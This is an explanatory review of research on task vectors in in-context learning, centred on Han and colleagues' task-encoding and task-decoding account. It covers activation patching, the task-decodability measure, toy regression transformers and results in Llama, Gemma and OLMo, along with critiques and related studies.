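# Task encoding and decoding in in-context learning: the findings of Han, Song, Gore and Agrawal

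## What did the paper set out to explain, and what does it claim?

In-context learning (ICL) is a language model's ability to do a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A prompt might read "apple, red; banana, yellow; grape, purple; lemon, ?", and a capable model continues with "yellow". Each worked example is a shot, so this prompt has three shots and a query. The latent task is the unstated rule, "name the fruit's usual colour", which the model can infer only from the examples.

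We can't tell from a right answer how the model got there. The network may work out the rule, hold it somewhere and apply it to the lemon. Or it may match the lemon to the most similar fruit in the prompt, the banana, and copy "yellow" without ever representing the rule. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue for a version of the first explanation. They studied transformers, the network design behind most current language models. They claim that during training, a transformer learns to represent different tasks in separate regions of its internal space at the same time as it learns to treat those tasks differently. They also claim that how clearly the tasks are separated predicts how well a model does a task from examples.

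### Task vectors

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds one vector for every token, the token's hidden state. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update for the last token of the prompt as

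$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$-th attention head, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m_\ell$ is the output of a small network that processes each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state after the final layer, so anything the examples contribute to the answer must reach the last token through attention.

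Activation patching is a way to find out what a hidden state does. Researchers run the model on some prompts, record a hidden state at one layer, and then substitute it for the hidden state at that layer while the model processes a different prompt. If the output changes, the patch caused the change. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave a model examples of a task followed by a dummy query, and recorded the last token's hidden state at an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on the real query with no examples and patched in the recorded state. The dummy query keeps the real query out of the recorded vector. Because the second run has no examples, any information about the task has to come from that single vector.

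Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models, the patched runs kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary ICL, while the same models with neither examples nor patch reached only 10–20%. Hendel and colleagues called the patched-in state a task vector, borrowing the name from earlier work where it meant a direction in the space of a model's weights. When they gave the model examples of "give the last item of the list" but patched in the task vector for "give the first item", it gave the first item 78% of the time.

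Todd and colleagues found something similar at the same time. They averaged the last token's hidden state over many antonym prompts and added the average at layer 12 of GPT-J while it read a single word with no examples. The model then produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. They also traced the effect to particular attention heads and summed the average outputs of ten of them, calling the sum a function vector. Over six tasks, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding the averaged hidden state raised it to only 9.5%. The effect drops sharply when the vector is added at a late layer, so they interpreted the vector as a trigger for computation that later layers carry out.

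(Adding a vector and replacing one are different operations. Han and colleagues blur them in their appendix, where the recipe is to "add" an averaged hidden state, "effectively replacing" the one already there.)

This work left two questions open. The first is why such vectors form at all. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they don't explain how a transformer builds the task vector or how it uses it. Twenty months later, *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still described the mechanism as poorly understood. It conjectures that a task vector amounts to one demonstration distilled from those in the prompt, which competes with Han and colleagues' explanation.

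The second question is why task vectors work so much better for some tasks than for others. By the standard in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a task vector has formed if patching it in works about as well as in-context learning and better than a prompt without examples. Hendel and colleagues' detailed results for Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, range from full success to near failure by that standard.

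| Task | No examples | Task vector | Ordinary ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Present tense to gerund | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Spanish to English | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Previous letter | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| English to French | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| English to Spanish | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

When the task is compressed into one vector, the model keeps almost all of its accuracy at translating from Spanish but loses two thirds of its accuracy at translating into Spanish, although it does both about equally well from examples. Todd and colleagues found a similar spread, from 19.7% for putting verbs into the past tense to 83.2% for naming capitals. They tested only queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples, so inability to do the task cannot explain the gap.

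### The Bayesian view, and what the paper adds to it

Han and colleagues build their answer on an older theory. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, with the first Bayesian reading of ICL. The idea is that documents have hidden themes, that a model has to guess the theme to predict the next word well, and that the same guessing works on a prompt full of examples. In the form that Han and colleagues use,

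$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid D)\, dz$$

where $D$ is the set of examples, $x$ the query, $y$ the answer and $z$ the latent task. The factor $p(z \mid D)$ is the probability of each task given the examples: infer the task. The factor $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the answer that each task would give to this query: apply it. The integral averages the answers, weighting each task by its probability.

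For example, suppose the possible tasks are the six bitwise operators AND, NAND, OR, NOR, XOR and XNOR, each of which turns two binary digits into one, and all six are equally likely at first. The examples "1, 1 → 1" and "0, 0 → 0" leave only AND and OR, each with probability one half. For the query "1, 0", AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the two answers are equally likely. A third example, "0, 1 → 0", eliminates OR, and the prediction becomes 0 with certainty. Xie and colleagues proved more generally that the weight on every wrong task goes to zero as examples accumulate, provided that the tasks differ enough to outweigh how unusual it is for a prompt to string unrelated examples together.

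Han and colleagues treat the two factors as two processes inside the network. In *task encoding*, the model infers the task by mapping prompts of different latent tasks to separate regions of hidden-state space. In *task decoding*, its later computation applies the task by following a task-specific procedure that depends on the region in which the hidden state lies. On this account, a task vector is a hidden state recorded from one of those regions, and patching it into another prompt makes the model run that region's procedure.

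None of this follows from the formula. Xie and colleagues derived what a model would predict if it fit its training distribution exactly, and their theorem doesn't describe the model's hidden states. A network could produce the correct average on the left-hand side without computing the two factors on the right as separate steps. Whether real transformers compute them separately is an empirical question, so the paper's claims depend on its experiments.

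The formula also simplifies the original version by Xie and colleagues, in which the output depends on both the latent task and the prompt, $p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})$. Han and colleagues drop the examples from that factor. This makes no difference for AND, since someone who knows that the operator is AND has nothing more to learn from the examples. It does matter in the paper's own small-transformer experiment, where the latent task is the basis, meaning the set of input dimensions that affect the output, while the weights on those dimensions change from prompt to prompt. The basis alone doesn't determine the output, so the model must also estimate the weights from the examples. "Decoding" in that experiment is therefore itself a kind of learning from examples.

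### Task decodability

Han and colleagues introduce task decodability (TD) to measure encoding, which they compute within a family of related tasks. The two families are the six bitwise operators and six part-of-speech tasks, such as "find the first noun in the sentence".

1. Run the model on 100 prompts for each task, normally 4-shot.
2. At one layer, record the hidden state of the token just before the answer.
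3. For each hidden state, find the ten nearest among all the others, leaving out the state itself, and guess the task that occurs most often among those ten.
4. The TD of a task is the share of its 100 hidden states for which the guess is right.

In symbols, with $\hat z_i$ for the guess on the $i$-th prompt of task $z$,

$$\mathrm{TD}(z) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}[\hat z_i = z]$$

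Han and colleagues repeat this at every layer and keep the layer with the highest average score. In Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, that is layer 15 for parts of speech and layer 13 for bitwise operators.

An AND prompt might have six AND prompts, three OR prompts and one null-class prompt among its ten nearest neighbours. The null class is a set of prompts with random answers, so there is no task to infer. AND wins the vote, and the prompt counts as correct. It would count the same if all ten neighbours were AND prompts, because the margin doesn't affect the result. With six tasks and the null class, random guessing would be right one time in seven, or about 14%. With only the six tasks, it would be right one time in six, or about 17%.

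The TD score depends on which tasks are in the pool. Noun-finding would look perfectly decodable next to bitwise AND, merely because their prompts share hardly any words. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the measure is meaningful only for tasks similar enough to be confused with each other. The hidden state used for TD also contains information from the query, whereas Hendel and colleagues recorded their vectors with a dummy query. TD therefore corresponds to $p(z \mid D)$ slightly less closely than the formula suggests.

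The paper uses "decoding" in two senses. In the main text, task decoding is the task-specific algorithm that produces the answer. In the appendix, the formal definition requires a simple function $G: \mathbb{R}^{d} \to \mathcal{Z}$ that recovers the task's label from the hidden state. The definition adds that the function should "condition the algorithm", but the mathematics doesn't express that requirement. TD measures only the recovery of the label, and the $G$ it uses is a nearest-neighbour vote that the researchers run outside the model.

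Task *decodability* (TD), despite its name, measures task *encoding*. A model could have a TD of 1 on XOR and still get XOR queries wrong because it has no working procedure for XOR. Han and colleagues allow for this in their discussion, where they say the bottleneck could be in encoding or decoding.

### The claims and their wording

Seungwook Han, Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Pulkit Agrawal, all of MIT, posted the first version of the paper on 16 December 2024 as "Emergence of Abstractions: Concept Encoding and Decoding Mechanism for In-Context Learning in Transformers". That version used "concept" wherever the later text uses "task". They revised the paper on 2 June 2025 and presented it under its present title that July at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

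Han and colleagues report that encoding and decoding emerge together in a small transformer trained from scratch on regression problems. They also report that in pretrained models from Google's Gemma-2 and Meta's Llama-3.1 families, ranging from 2 to 70 billion parameters, tasks with higher task decodability tend to have higher in-context learning accuracy. The two also rise together over the pretraining of OLMo-7B, an open model with public checkpoints. Finally, they report that finetuning the early layers can improve both encoding and accuracy more than finetuning the late ones.

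Han, Song and colleagues have changed how strongly they link encoding to accuracy. Their first abstract called the quality of the encoding "causally related and predictive" of ICL performance, while the ICML abstract says only that it "predicts" performance. But on their web page about the work, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) still describe TD as "causally related to ICL performance", based on experiments with the number of examples, finetuning and prompting. Other researchers have cited the paper for a more modest claim. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) lists it among the evidence that task vectors occur in both small and large models, and adds that little is known about how these vectors improve performance once inserted.

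Even the word "predicts" can mislead, because TD saves little work as a forecast. Computing it takes a hundred prompts per task with the task already known, and anyone who has those prompts can let the model complete them and count the correct answers. Yet the lay summary on the ICML page for *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* says that the separation of tasks shows how well a model will do "before we even test the model". TD's value would have to lie in explaining accuracy, so dropping the word "causally" makes a large difference. Common tasks such as finding nouns might have both a clear encoding and a well-practised procedure simply because they appear often in pretraining text. TD and accuracy would then rise together even if improving the encoding did not improve the answers.

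## Do encoding and decoding emerge together when a small transformer is trained?

The evidence for joint emergence comes from a transformer small enough to train in about eight hours on one graphics processor. Han and colleagues gave it a single kind of problem, linear regression. Every sequence has 20 examples, each a random input $x$ of 16 numbers followed by an output

$$y = w \cdot x + \varepsilon$$

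where $\varepsilon$ is a little noise and $w$ holds 16 weights that stay the same throughout the sequence. The network has to predict each output from the examples before it. For every new sequence Han and colleagues draw fresh weights from a normal distribution and then set 12 of the 16 to zero. The four dimensions that keep their weights are the basis. There are four possible bases with no dimension in common, for instance dimensions 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16. The basis is the latent task, so the network gets no label for it.

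The network has the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and 8 attention heads. (The main text gives its hidden states 128 numbers, the appendix 256. The stated total of 9.5 million parameters fits 256.)

Inferring the basis saves examples. Before the first example, the best guess has an expected squared error of 4, one unit for each active weight. If there is no noise, each example then pins down one direction in the space of possible weights, and after $n$ examples least squares leaves an expected error of

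$$4 - n \ \text{ (basis known)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad 4 - \tfrac{n}{4} \ \text{ (all 16 dimensions possible)}$$

until the error reaches zero. So four examples suffice if the learner knows the basis, while a learner that ignores the bases still has an error of 3 at that point and needs 16 examples. Averaged over the 20 predictions in a sequence, the errors are 0.5 and 1.7.

Any of the four bases can fit four examples perfectly, but only the correct one will also fit a fifth. A learner that is given the list of bases therefore needs only one more example than one that is also told which basis is correct.

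### Three points in training

At three points in training, Han and colleagues examined the layer 5 hidden states at the 20th output of 100 sequences per basis. They projected these states into two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together. They also compared the network's error after each number of examples with that of standard regression methods.

| Point | Hidden states at layer 5 | Method that the errors resemble |
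|---|---|---|
| (a) | Bases mixed together | 16-dimensional weighted lasso |
| (b) | Basis 1 separate, the other three in one cluster | Beginning to switch to 4-dimensional regression |
| (c) | All four separate | 4-dimensional regression |

(Lasso is a form of regression that favours solutions in which many weights are zero.)

The loss curves fit this account better than Han and colleagues point out. The error on basis 1 drops abruptly at epoch 10 (an epoch is a fixed stretch of training), while the errors on the other three bases drop a little at epoch 10 and again at epoch 40. In the noiseless arithmetic above, learning to recognise basis 1 cuts the error on that basis from 1.7 to 0.5 in one step. The network can then also recognise that a sequence does not use basis 1, which leaves 12 possible dimensions instead of 16 and cuts the average error on the other three bases from 1.7 to 1.3.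 Learning to recognise each of those bases later cuts it to 0.5.

### Do the later layers use the encoding?

Clusters on a map could be a by-product that the rest of the network does not use. Han and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They averaged the layer-5 hidden states over many sequences with one basis and patched the average into sequences with the same basis or a different one.

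At epoch 20, point (b), swaps among bases 2, 3 and 4 lowered the loss slightly or had no effect, while swaps between basis 1 and that cluster raised it sharply. At the end of training, patching in the average for the correct basis lowered the loss more noticeably, and patching in the average for any other basis raised it a lot. The network therefore responded to the same number of distinct groups as the map showed, two at epoch 20 and four at the end. This match is the experiment's best evidence that later layers use the encoding.

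It's less clear what the patch did. If it replaced the query's hidden state, it would have erased the query, since an average over many sequences contains no information about this particular $x$. The model can't predict $w \cdot x$ without $x$, so the loss should have risen even for the correct basis. It fell, so Han and colleagues presumably added the average to the existing state or patched other tokens. In that case, a wrong average might raise the loss partly because any large, unrelated vector would. Patching in a random vector of the same length would be a useful control.

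A rise in loss also doesn't show that the network switched to the procedure for the patched-in basis. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, ran a more specific test. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain is a task. When the set is small, the network memorises the chains and works out which one it is looking at. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, the second layer's attention averages those vectors, and a final feedforward block combines the average with the current state to predict the next:

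$$c_n = \frac{f(s_0, s_1) + f(s_1, s_2) + \dots + f(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad \text{prediction} = g(c_n, s_n)$$

Here $s_0, \dots, s_n$ are the states so far, $f$ is the encoder, $g$ is the decoder and $c_n$ is the task vector. When Gibson and colleagues patched the task vector for chain B into a sequence from chain A, the network predicted according to B's transition probabilities rather than merely getting worse at A.

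They also used simple linear readouts to test what the vector contains. The results suggested that it holds the probability of each memorised chain given the sequence, which is the factor $p(z \mid D)$ in the Bayesian formula, rather than the transition frequencies observed so far. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, reached the same view with small transformers trained on dice rolls, Markov chains and linear regression. On tasks from the training set, the hidden state is roughly an average of the learned task vectors, weighted according to the Bayesian probabilities of the tasks.

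That is compatible with the separate clusters that Han and colleagues found. They recorded hidden states after 20 examples, when a good learner is practically certain of the basis and nearly all the weight falls on one vector. If their network works the same way, hidden states recorded after two or three examples should lie between the clusters.

### Tasks that the network does not separate

Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with six bases in 24 dimensions. The bases and their losses separated again, but much more slowly. The network learned one basis after about 100 epochs and a second after about 200, and it didn't distinguish the other four until around epoch 300.

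The bases separated only partially when they overlapped. This variant had eight bases, four within the first eight dimensions and four within the last eight. At about epoch 5, the loss fell steeply, by the same amount for every basis, and the hidden states split into two groups. The bases within each group stayed entangled. Han and colleagues suggest that related tasks in natural text may stay entangled too. But this run lasted 50 epochs, and four of the six bases in the other variant took six times as long to separate, so the network may have needed more training.

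The variant that matters most for the theory is a mixture of four families of functions: linear, sparse linear, quadratic, and leaky ReLU (a linear function whose negative outputs are scaled down). Han and colleagues write in the main text that the network learned every family except the quadratic one, but its hidden states for the different families overlapped heavily. On a web page of extra results for the paper's reviewers, they add that task decodability barely changed over training and that the network didn't form separate task vectors. The text of their appendix contradicts this, describing a different mixture (linear, cubic and sinusoidal functions) and reporting clearly separate clusters. The main text and the reviewers' page agree in detail, so the result to go by is that no separate task vectors formed.

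The failure on quadratic functions is probably weak evidence about encoding. A quadratic function of 16 inputs has 136 independent coefficients, and if the sequences had 20 examples as in the main experiment, no method could have estimated them.

For the other three families, Han and colleagues propose that the network needed no separate encodings because one linear-regression procedure works for all three. They supported this by pruning, removing attention heads one at a time and measuring how much the error grew. In the mixture, the same heads mattered for all three families. In the original experiment, different heads mattered for different bases. In layer 5, head 5 mattered for one basis and head 3 for another. Han and colleagues call this direct evidence that the network implements structurally distinct algorithms for the four bases.

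This experiment doesn't clearly show that the model learns a different decoding algorithm for each basis. The bases first become clearly separate at layer 5, so a head there that matters for only one basis may well be helping to detect that basis rather than to decode. Han and colleagues also define an algorithm as a class of statistical methods for regression. By that definition, all four bases use the same algorithm, 4-dimensional regression, on different inputs. The "task-specific decoding" could be a single routine, with the encoding selecting which four dimensions it uses.

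The shared-procedure explanation also has a gap. An output of −1 means that $w \cdot x = -1$ if the function is linear, but $w \cdot x = -2$ if it's a leaky ReLU that halves negative values. To do well on both families, a network has to distinguish them and treat negative outputs accordingly. So either the trained network was less accurate than it could have been, or it represented the family in a way that didn't produce clusters in the layers examined.

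Han and colleagues cite *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) as support for a structure common to these families. Transformers learning regression from examples usually go through a long plateau during which the loss hardly moves. Kim and colleagues found that training on several families at once shortens it. A network took 35,600 steps to leave the plateau when trained on linear regression alone, and 1,900 when trained on it with five other tasks. They also found that a network saved as it left the plateau on one task quickly learned another. So something carries over between tasks, but it also carries over to and from sparse parity, where the output is the product of a few hidden inputs that are each +1 or −1, and linear regression can't solve that. Kim and colleagues leave open what the common structure is, but they ruled out the induction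 head, a circuit that looks for earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts whatever followed them. Training a network on a retrieval task that requires this circuit didn't significantly shorten the later plateaus.

Even when tasks differ in a simple way, a clean task vector isn't guaranteed. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes three-layer transformers trained on 6-dimensional linear regression, where the task is the weight vector. Given a task vector and no examples, the models had an error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing, but this was still higher than with ordinary ICL. The vectors appeared with only one prompt format, which had a placeholder token at the start and nothing between input and output. They did not appear with the format that Hendel and colleagues used for language models. They were also less distinct in deeper networks, where the information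 seemed to spread over several layers. To get strong vectors at a known place, the researchers had to add a term to the training loss that rewards them.

So a transformer can learn from examples without forming separate task vectors. Gibson and colleagues found this too when they trained their network on more than about 94 chains. It first formed an induction head, which estimates the transition frequencies directly from the sequence without identifying the chain. The encoding–decoding account is best supported when there are a few discrete tasks and identifying the right one greatly reduces the number of examples needed.

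### How close together do the two emerge?

Han and colleagues' measurements are too coarse to show that the network learns to encode and decode "simultaneously", as they claim. The error on basis 1 drops at epoch 10, while they report in the appendix that separation starts to appear at epoch 20. They base this on maps from epochs 5, 20 and 100, so basis 1 could have separated at any time between epochs 5 and 20, before or after the error dropped. For the other three bases, the error drops at epoch 40, and the maps show only that they separated sometime between epochs 20 and 100.

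Han et al. also computed task decodability during training, which could show whether encoding or decoding emerges first. They report that decodability rises as error drops, but they don't estimate a lag between the two. In discussing this result, they say that basis 1 separates at point (a), but in the main text they describe the bases as still mixed at that point.

The staggered order doesn't appear reliably either. In two of three repeat runs with different random starting weights, one basis had its own loss curve, while in the third all four bases improved together. This variation is expected because the bases are equally hard, so any difference in when they are learned is due to chance. The third run doesn't count against joint emergence, but it provides only one event, rather than two, for comparing the timing of encoding and decoding.

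There is also a reason to expect joint emergence before looking at any data. Training adjusts each part of a network in proportion to how much a small change there would reduce the error. If later layers ignore the encoding, improving it doesn't reduce the error, so there is no pressure to improve it. And if the encoding is the same for every task, later layers have nothing on which to base different procedures. A toy model makes this precise. Let $u$ be how well the encoding separates the tasks and $v$ how strongly later layers respond to it, and suppose that only the product matters, with loss $\tfrac12(1-uv)^2$. Gradient descent then gives

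$$\frac{du}{dt} = v\,(1-uv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u\,(1-uv)$$

$u$ and $v$ each grow at a rate proportional to the other, and $u^2 - v^2$ never changes. If both start near zero, they have to rise almost together. Han and colleagues infer from the timing that encoding and decoding are "mutually dependent". That is very likely true, but it would be true of almost any two-stage solution learned end to end. The more informative result is that the network learned a two-stage solution at all, since the mixture of function families shows that it doesn't always do so.

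The toy model also shows that encoding could emerge before decoding if the encoding has some other, easier use. Kim and colleagues found such a case. During the plateau, their networks used the examples to tell which family a function came from and answered with the best fixed guess for that family. They learned to estimate the function itself only after the plateau. In one mixture, the weights averaged −0.5 for linear functions and 0.5 for quadratic ones, so the best fixed guess differed between the families and telling them apart helped immediately. In the experiment of Han and colleagues, the weights average zero, so the best fixed guess is zero for every basis, and recognising the basis does not help until the network can do regression. Giving each basis a different average weight might be enough to make encoding emerge first.

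Two parts that depend on each other can also start at different times. Gibson and colleagues showed this for the induction head, which needs one layer to mark each position with the state before it and a second layer to search for matching marks. On ordinary data, both parts initially grow in proportion to training time $t$, because each is slightly useful on its own. When they removed a small correlation in the data that had favoured the marking, the matching still grew as $t$, but the marking grew only as $t^2$, driven by the matching. They also tested directly whether decoding depends on encoding, by giving the decoder the true identity of the chain during training. Memorisation sped up so much that it could outpace the induction head with about ten times as many chains. Han and colleagues ran no comparable test, though it would be easy to give their network the basis and measure how much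 sooner 4-dimensional regression appears.

Li and Webb (2026) examine timing most closely, in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*. They trained transformers to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens that follow either the rule ABA or the rule ABB. Certain attention heads infer the rule from one example, and a rotation of the hidden state in later layers then selects the correct answer token. Throughout training, Li and Webb swapped the average hidden state for one rule with that for the other and measured what they call the flip rate, the share of cases in which the network gave exactly the answer that the other rule requires.

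Flip rate and accuracy rose together when the vocabulary had 500 tokens or more, but with 50 or 100 tokens the flip rate rose long after accuracy did. At 50 tokens, a 12-layer network had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy converged, and took about 6.5 times as long to develop the rule representation. Li and Webb think it first relied on simple statistics of the tokens. A 2-layer network trained on the same data had reached a flip rate of 96% by the time its accuracy converged, apparently because it was too small to use the statistical shortcut.

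A network can therefore perform well long before it has a usable encoding, depending on how varied the data are and how large the network is. But the flip rate is high only when the heads that infer the rule and the rotation that applies it both work. Li and Webb didn't time the two separately, so it's still unknown which forms first.

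## Does a clearer task representation predict better performance in language models?

Han and colleagues wrote all the training data for their small-transformer experiment, so they knew which tasks the network had to distinguish. A pretrained language model has learned from a vast amount of text, and nobody knows in advance which tasks it represents separately. To find out, Han and colleagues wrote twelve tasks in two families and compared each task's decodability (TD) with the model's accuracy on it.

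### The twelve tasks

In the part-of-speech family, the input is a sentence from the *Wall Street Journal* and the answer is its first noun, adjective, verb, adverb, preposition or pronoun. For a sentence like "The company said it quickly sold old shares to investors", the answers would be "company", "old", "said", "quickly", "to" and "it". In the bitwise family, the input is two 5-digit binary numbers, and one of six operators combines them digit by digit. For 10110 and 11010, the outputs are:

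| Operator | Output | Operator | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 10010 | NAND | 01101 |
| OR | 11110 | NOR | 00001 |
| XOR | 01100 | XNOR | 10011 |

The prompt never names the part of speech or the operator. In the null class, the answer is a random word from the sentence or a string of random digits.

Within a family, the inputs for all tasks come from the same distribution, so only the answers in the examples can reveal the task.

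One example can be enough to identify the operator, since the six outputs in the table all differ, but other inputs are less informative. AND and XNOR, for instance, differ only when both digits are 0, and no two operators are harder to tell apart. Four random examples contain 20 pairs of digits, so the chance that they never show the combination that distinguishes AND from XNOR is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. XOR and XNOR each differ from two other operators on only one combination, which raises their chance of remaining ambiguous to about 0.6%. When a model fails with four examples, the prompt therefore almost always contained enough evidence to identify the operator.

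### Results for Llama-3.1 8B

TD in Llama-3.1 8B peaks near the middle of the network (layers 15 and 13 for the two task families). Han and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier layers encode the task and later layers apply it. TD also rises with the number of examples, though much more for some tasks than for others. With ten examples, the hidden states for Noun, Pronoun, AND and OR form distinct clusters on a UMAP plot, while those for Adjective, Preposition, XOR and XNOR still overlap with the null class.

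In both families, tasks with higher TD tend to have higher accuracy. The tasks that overlap with the null class have low accuracy and improve less with extra examples. Han and colleagues conjecture that the model fails on these tasks because it doesn't encode them accurately.

The relation holds only within a family of tasks. With four examples, the average TD is 0.68 for parts of speech and 0.43 for bitwise operators, but the average accuracy is about 26% for both. One likely reason is that TD captures only part of what a part-of-speech task requires. A model that has inferred "give a noun" rather than "give the first noun" could have a perfectly distinct cluster for nouns and still answer "shares" instead of "company". The rule "give a pronoun" would still produce the right answer, because the example sentence has only one pronoun. So accuracy can differ between tasks for reasons unrelated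 to how clearly the model encodes them.

### A simpler explanation for the bitwise results

Han and colleagues matched the inputs across tasks, but the tasks differ in how often they output a 1. If the input digits are random, AND and NOR output a 1 a quarter of the time, and OR and NAND three quarters of the time. XOR and XNOR output a 1 half the time, as do the random digits of the null class.

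A hidden state that tracked only how many 1s the answers contain would therefore separate AND from OR but leave XOR and XNOR mixed up with the null class. The map shows this pattern. The TD scores are also roughly what such a state would produce. A 4-shot prompt has 20 output digits. Someone who saw only the number of 1s among them could identify the operator for about 45% of prompts with AND, NOR, OR or NAND, and for about 25% of prompts with XOR or XNOR. The average is 0.38, not far below the measured 0.43.

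Counting the 0s and 1s in the answers would make accuracy differ in the same direction as TD. A model that always answered 00000 because most of the digits are 0s would be right on $0.75^5$, or 24%, of AND queries. Always answering 11111 would work equally well for OR. For XOR, any fixed answer is right only 3% of the time. TD and accuracy would then be correlated across the six operators even though the model had inferred none of them.

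Counting probably doesn't fully explain the pattern. It can't distinguish AND from NOR, and always giving the best fixed answer would yield an average accuracy of 17%, less than the 26% that Han and colleagues measured. But it explains the pattern at least as well as their own suggestion that models encode AND and OR well because these are common in language. NAND isn't a common word, yet they list it with AND, OR and NOR as the operators that models encode best. A fairer set of tasks is easy to construct, because exactly six two-input operators output a 1 half the time: XOR, XNOR, "copy the first number", "copy the second number", and the two copy operators with every digit flipped.

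### Other models, and OLMo during pretraining

TD and accuracy are also positively correlated in Gemma-2 2B, 9B and 27B and in Llama-3.1 70B. In all of these models, the signs of encoding and decoding are clearest for Noun, Pronoun and Verb among the parts of speech, and for AND, NAND, OR and NOR among the operators. Han and colleagues suspect that the models learned similar task vectors because they were trained on similar sources, such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia. If so, the models aren't independent tests, because whatever makes XOR hard for one probably makes it hard for the others, and the same correlation would appear in each.

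Mamba-2 8B is a more distinct case. It isn't a transformer but a recurrent model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. Its hidden states for the parts of speech become separable at layer 33, where TD peaks. In the paper, Han and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between TD and accuracy for this model, while on their web page Han and colleagues say that it is less clear for the bitwise tasks. (The text of their appendix describes a two-layer LSTM, an older recurrent design, but the plot that goes with it is for Mamba-2.)

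Han and colleagues measured TD and accuracy at checkpoints from OLMo-7B's pretraining, using 4-shot prompts and 1,000 test examples per task. Averaged over the twelve tasks, TD and accuracy rise together, and more gradually than in the small transformer. Han and colleagues attribute the gradual rise to the many tasks that a language model learns at once. The average would look gradual even if the model learned each task abruptly, at a different time.

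The joint rise in TD and accuracy is weak evidence for a link between them, since nearly every ability of a language model improves during pretraining. Vocabulary and arithmetic would also improve together. A more informative test would be whether accuracy rises early on the same tasks where TD rises early.

All of these models date from 2024, and the newest systems are far more capable. If a model answered nearly every query correctly in all twelve tasks, there would be almost no differences in accuracy for TD to predict.

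### What could produce the correlation

Han and colleagues draw lines of best fit through their plots but don't give a correlation coefficient in the text. With six tasks in a family, a coefficient has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The six bitwise operators provide even less information than their number suggests, because they fall into two groups, four that the models encode relatively well and two that they don't.

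The number of examples in the prompt and how common the task is in pretraining text could also each raise both TD and accuracy. More examples give the model more evidence about the task, but they also show the answer format and provide more cases to copy from. Comparing individual prompts with the same task and number of examples would control for both factors. For instance, a study could test whether the model answers four-example AND prompts correctly more often when the hidden state's nearest neighbours are also AND prompts. Han and colleagues compare tasks rather than individual prompts, so they don't test this.

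The choice of layer matters less. Taking the best of 32 layers inflates TD slightly, but each layer's average rests on hundreds of hidden states, so the inflation is probably a few hundredths at most. The choice also doesn't depend on accuracy, so it can't create the correlation by itself. But it could understate TD for individual tasks. For example, if XOR is decodable only at layer 18, measuring at layer 13 misses it.

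A bigger problem is that TD depends on which tasks are in the pool. Suppose a hidden state perfectly encodes the proportion of 1s and nothing else. AND would then be indistinguishable from NOR and have a TD of about 1/2, while XOR would be indistinguishable from both XNOR and the null class and have a TD of about 1/3. Without the null class, all six operators would score 1/2 and the correlation with accuracy would disappear, even though the model and its answers had not changed. Restricting the pool to similar tasks, as Han and colleagues advise, doesn't solve this problem.

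A high TD doesn't guarantee that the model uses the information. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) finds that information about the task's identity is present through much of the prompt, but in an "inert" form. Only the hidden states at a few key tokens work as task vectors, meaning that they make the model do the task when transferred to a prompt without examples. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) also reports a gap between what a researcher can decode from a hidden state and what changes the model's behaviour.

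### Tasks with two steps

Han and colleagues list the lack of tasks that require multi-step reasoning as a limitation. Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2026) studied such tasks in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*. A typical prompt is "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai," and the answer is "Beijing". Countries do not appear in the prompt, so the model could either identify the city's country and then that country's capital, or go directly from the city to the capital.

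Hong and colleagues patched the outputs of individual attention heads in Gemma-2 27B between prompts with different tasks. Suppose one prompt asks for calling codes and ends with "Oshawa", a city in Canada, while another asks for capitals and ends with "Florence". If a head represents the country, patching its output from the first prompt into the second should produce "Ottawa", which is the correct answer to neither prompt. In one experiment with 20 examples per prompt, patching a single pair of heads in layer 24 moved the expected capital into the model's top ten answers at least 73% of the time, and into first place more than 40%. Without the patch, the expected capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, distinguish prompts that ask for capitals from those that ask for calling codes.

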